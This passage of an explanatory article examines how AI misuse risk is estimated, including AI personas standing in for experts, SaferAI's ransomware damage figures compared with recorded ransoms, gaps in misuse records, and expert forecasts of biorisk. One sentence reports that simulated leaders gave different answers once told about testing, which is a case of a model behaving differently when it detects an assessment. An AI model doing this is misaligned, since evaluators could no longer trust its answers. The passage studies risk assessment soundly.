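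Nobody has checked the human experts' estimates either, and the personas' and experts' estimates probably draw on many of the same ransomware reports. Lorenz and Fritz accept that experts are fallible and treat agreement with them only as supporting evidence.

The 22 experts at the workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe were divided about simulated experts. Some objected that the method is new and has little evidence to support it. But many wanted researchers to test it properly, because few people understand both AI and a field such as cybersecurity, and their time is expensive. Three of the paper's authors had also worked on the SaferAI models, so the paper isn't an independent review of those models.

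The paper also warns of circularity, because AI systems would be estimating the danger of AI systems. A model that recognises a risk assessment might give biased answers. This concern is plausible, since the simulated leaders became much less willing to start a war after one sentence about testing. Jackson and colleagues add that policymakers may trust human experts more even where a language model forecasts equally well, and they suggest combining the two.

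Since these catastrophes haven't happened, nobody can check a whole model of them against past cases. The participants proposed checking single parts of a model instead, for example by comparing its estimate of uplift with the result of a trial with volunteers. Modellers can also vary each input to see which ones matter, or build several models of the same risk. If three models disagree about the total risk but all rank the same defence first, that ranking is useful to a decision maker, unless it comes from an assumption the models share.

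### Estimates and the record of misuse

SaferAI's team did compare its ransomware figures with some records. It estimated that each gang member would earn perhaps $150,000 a year after costs, which it found plausible. If the roughly 3,000 people working as affiliates all brought in ransoms at the same rate, the world total would be about $600 million a year, reasonably close to the $813 million that a company tracking cryptocurrency payments recorded for 2024.

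This is a useful check against gross errors, but a weak test of the model. It depends on the team's own assumption about how many affiliates there are, and errors in different parts could cancel out. The model matches less well with data on LockBit, which the team gives as an example of a supplier to such gangs. In the United States, LockBit's affiliates collected $91 million from about 1,700 attacks between 2020 and 2023, or $53,000 per attack. The model's figure is $165,000. Its victims may be richer on average than LockBit's were, but a threefold difference in this part of the model changes the estimated ransom income threefold.

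The added effect of AI is harder to check. Murray and colleagues point out that if a model predicts a tenfold increase in damage and the yearly figures don't change, reviewers will know something is wrong. A smaller effect could easily go unnoticed. In the surveys SaferAI's team used, the average cost of recovering from a ransomware attack rose by about half from 2023 to 2024 and then fell by nearly half the next year. If AI had added 20% to the damage in either year, nobody could have seen it in those numbers.

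AI companies and security firms publish cases of misuse, which show that attackers use AI but not how much it helps them overall. The SaferAI report cites Anthropic for cases in 2025 in which AI gave attackers meaningful help. Murray and colleagues cite an analysis that drew on more than 12,000 incidents involving AI and used data from Google's threat intelligence staff. These records contradict any prediction that criminals would ignore AI. They can't show whether the personas were right that AI would hinder the most skilled spies, because they would omit any spy whom AI helped to stay hidden.

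The records are also incomplete, which could lead people to overestimate or underestimate misuse. A company can observe people who misuse the models it runs, but not a gang that runs an openly available model on its own computers. Attackers rarely publish their failures, and victims may keep quiet to protect their reputation. Participants in the workshop also worried that AI developers choose which cases to publicise. A rise in reported misuse could therefore mean that attacks have increased, detection has improved or companies have become more willing to disclose cases.

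*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 general forecasters on the chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people. The median expert put it at 0.3% a year, rising to 1.5% if language models gained certain abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems. Most participants didn't expect those abilities before 2030. According to *Forecasting Biosecurity Risks from LLMs*, a post about the same study, models already had some of them.

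These forecasters expected AI's capabilities to arrive later than they did, while the experts who predicted the results of the 2025 laboratory trial overestimated how much AI would help novices. An analyst could make both mistakes and still reach a reasonable overall estimate by luck. The estimates of 0.3% and 1.5% are almost impossible to check, because twenty years without such an epidemic would be likely if either were correct.
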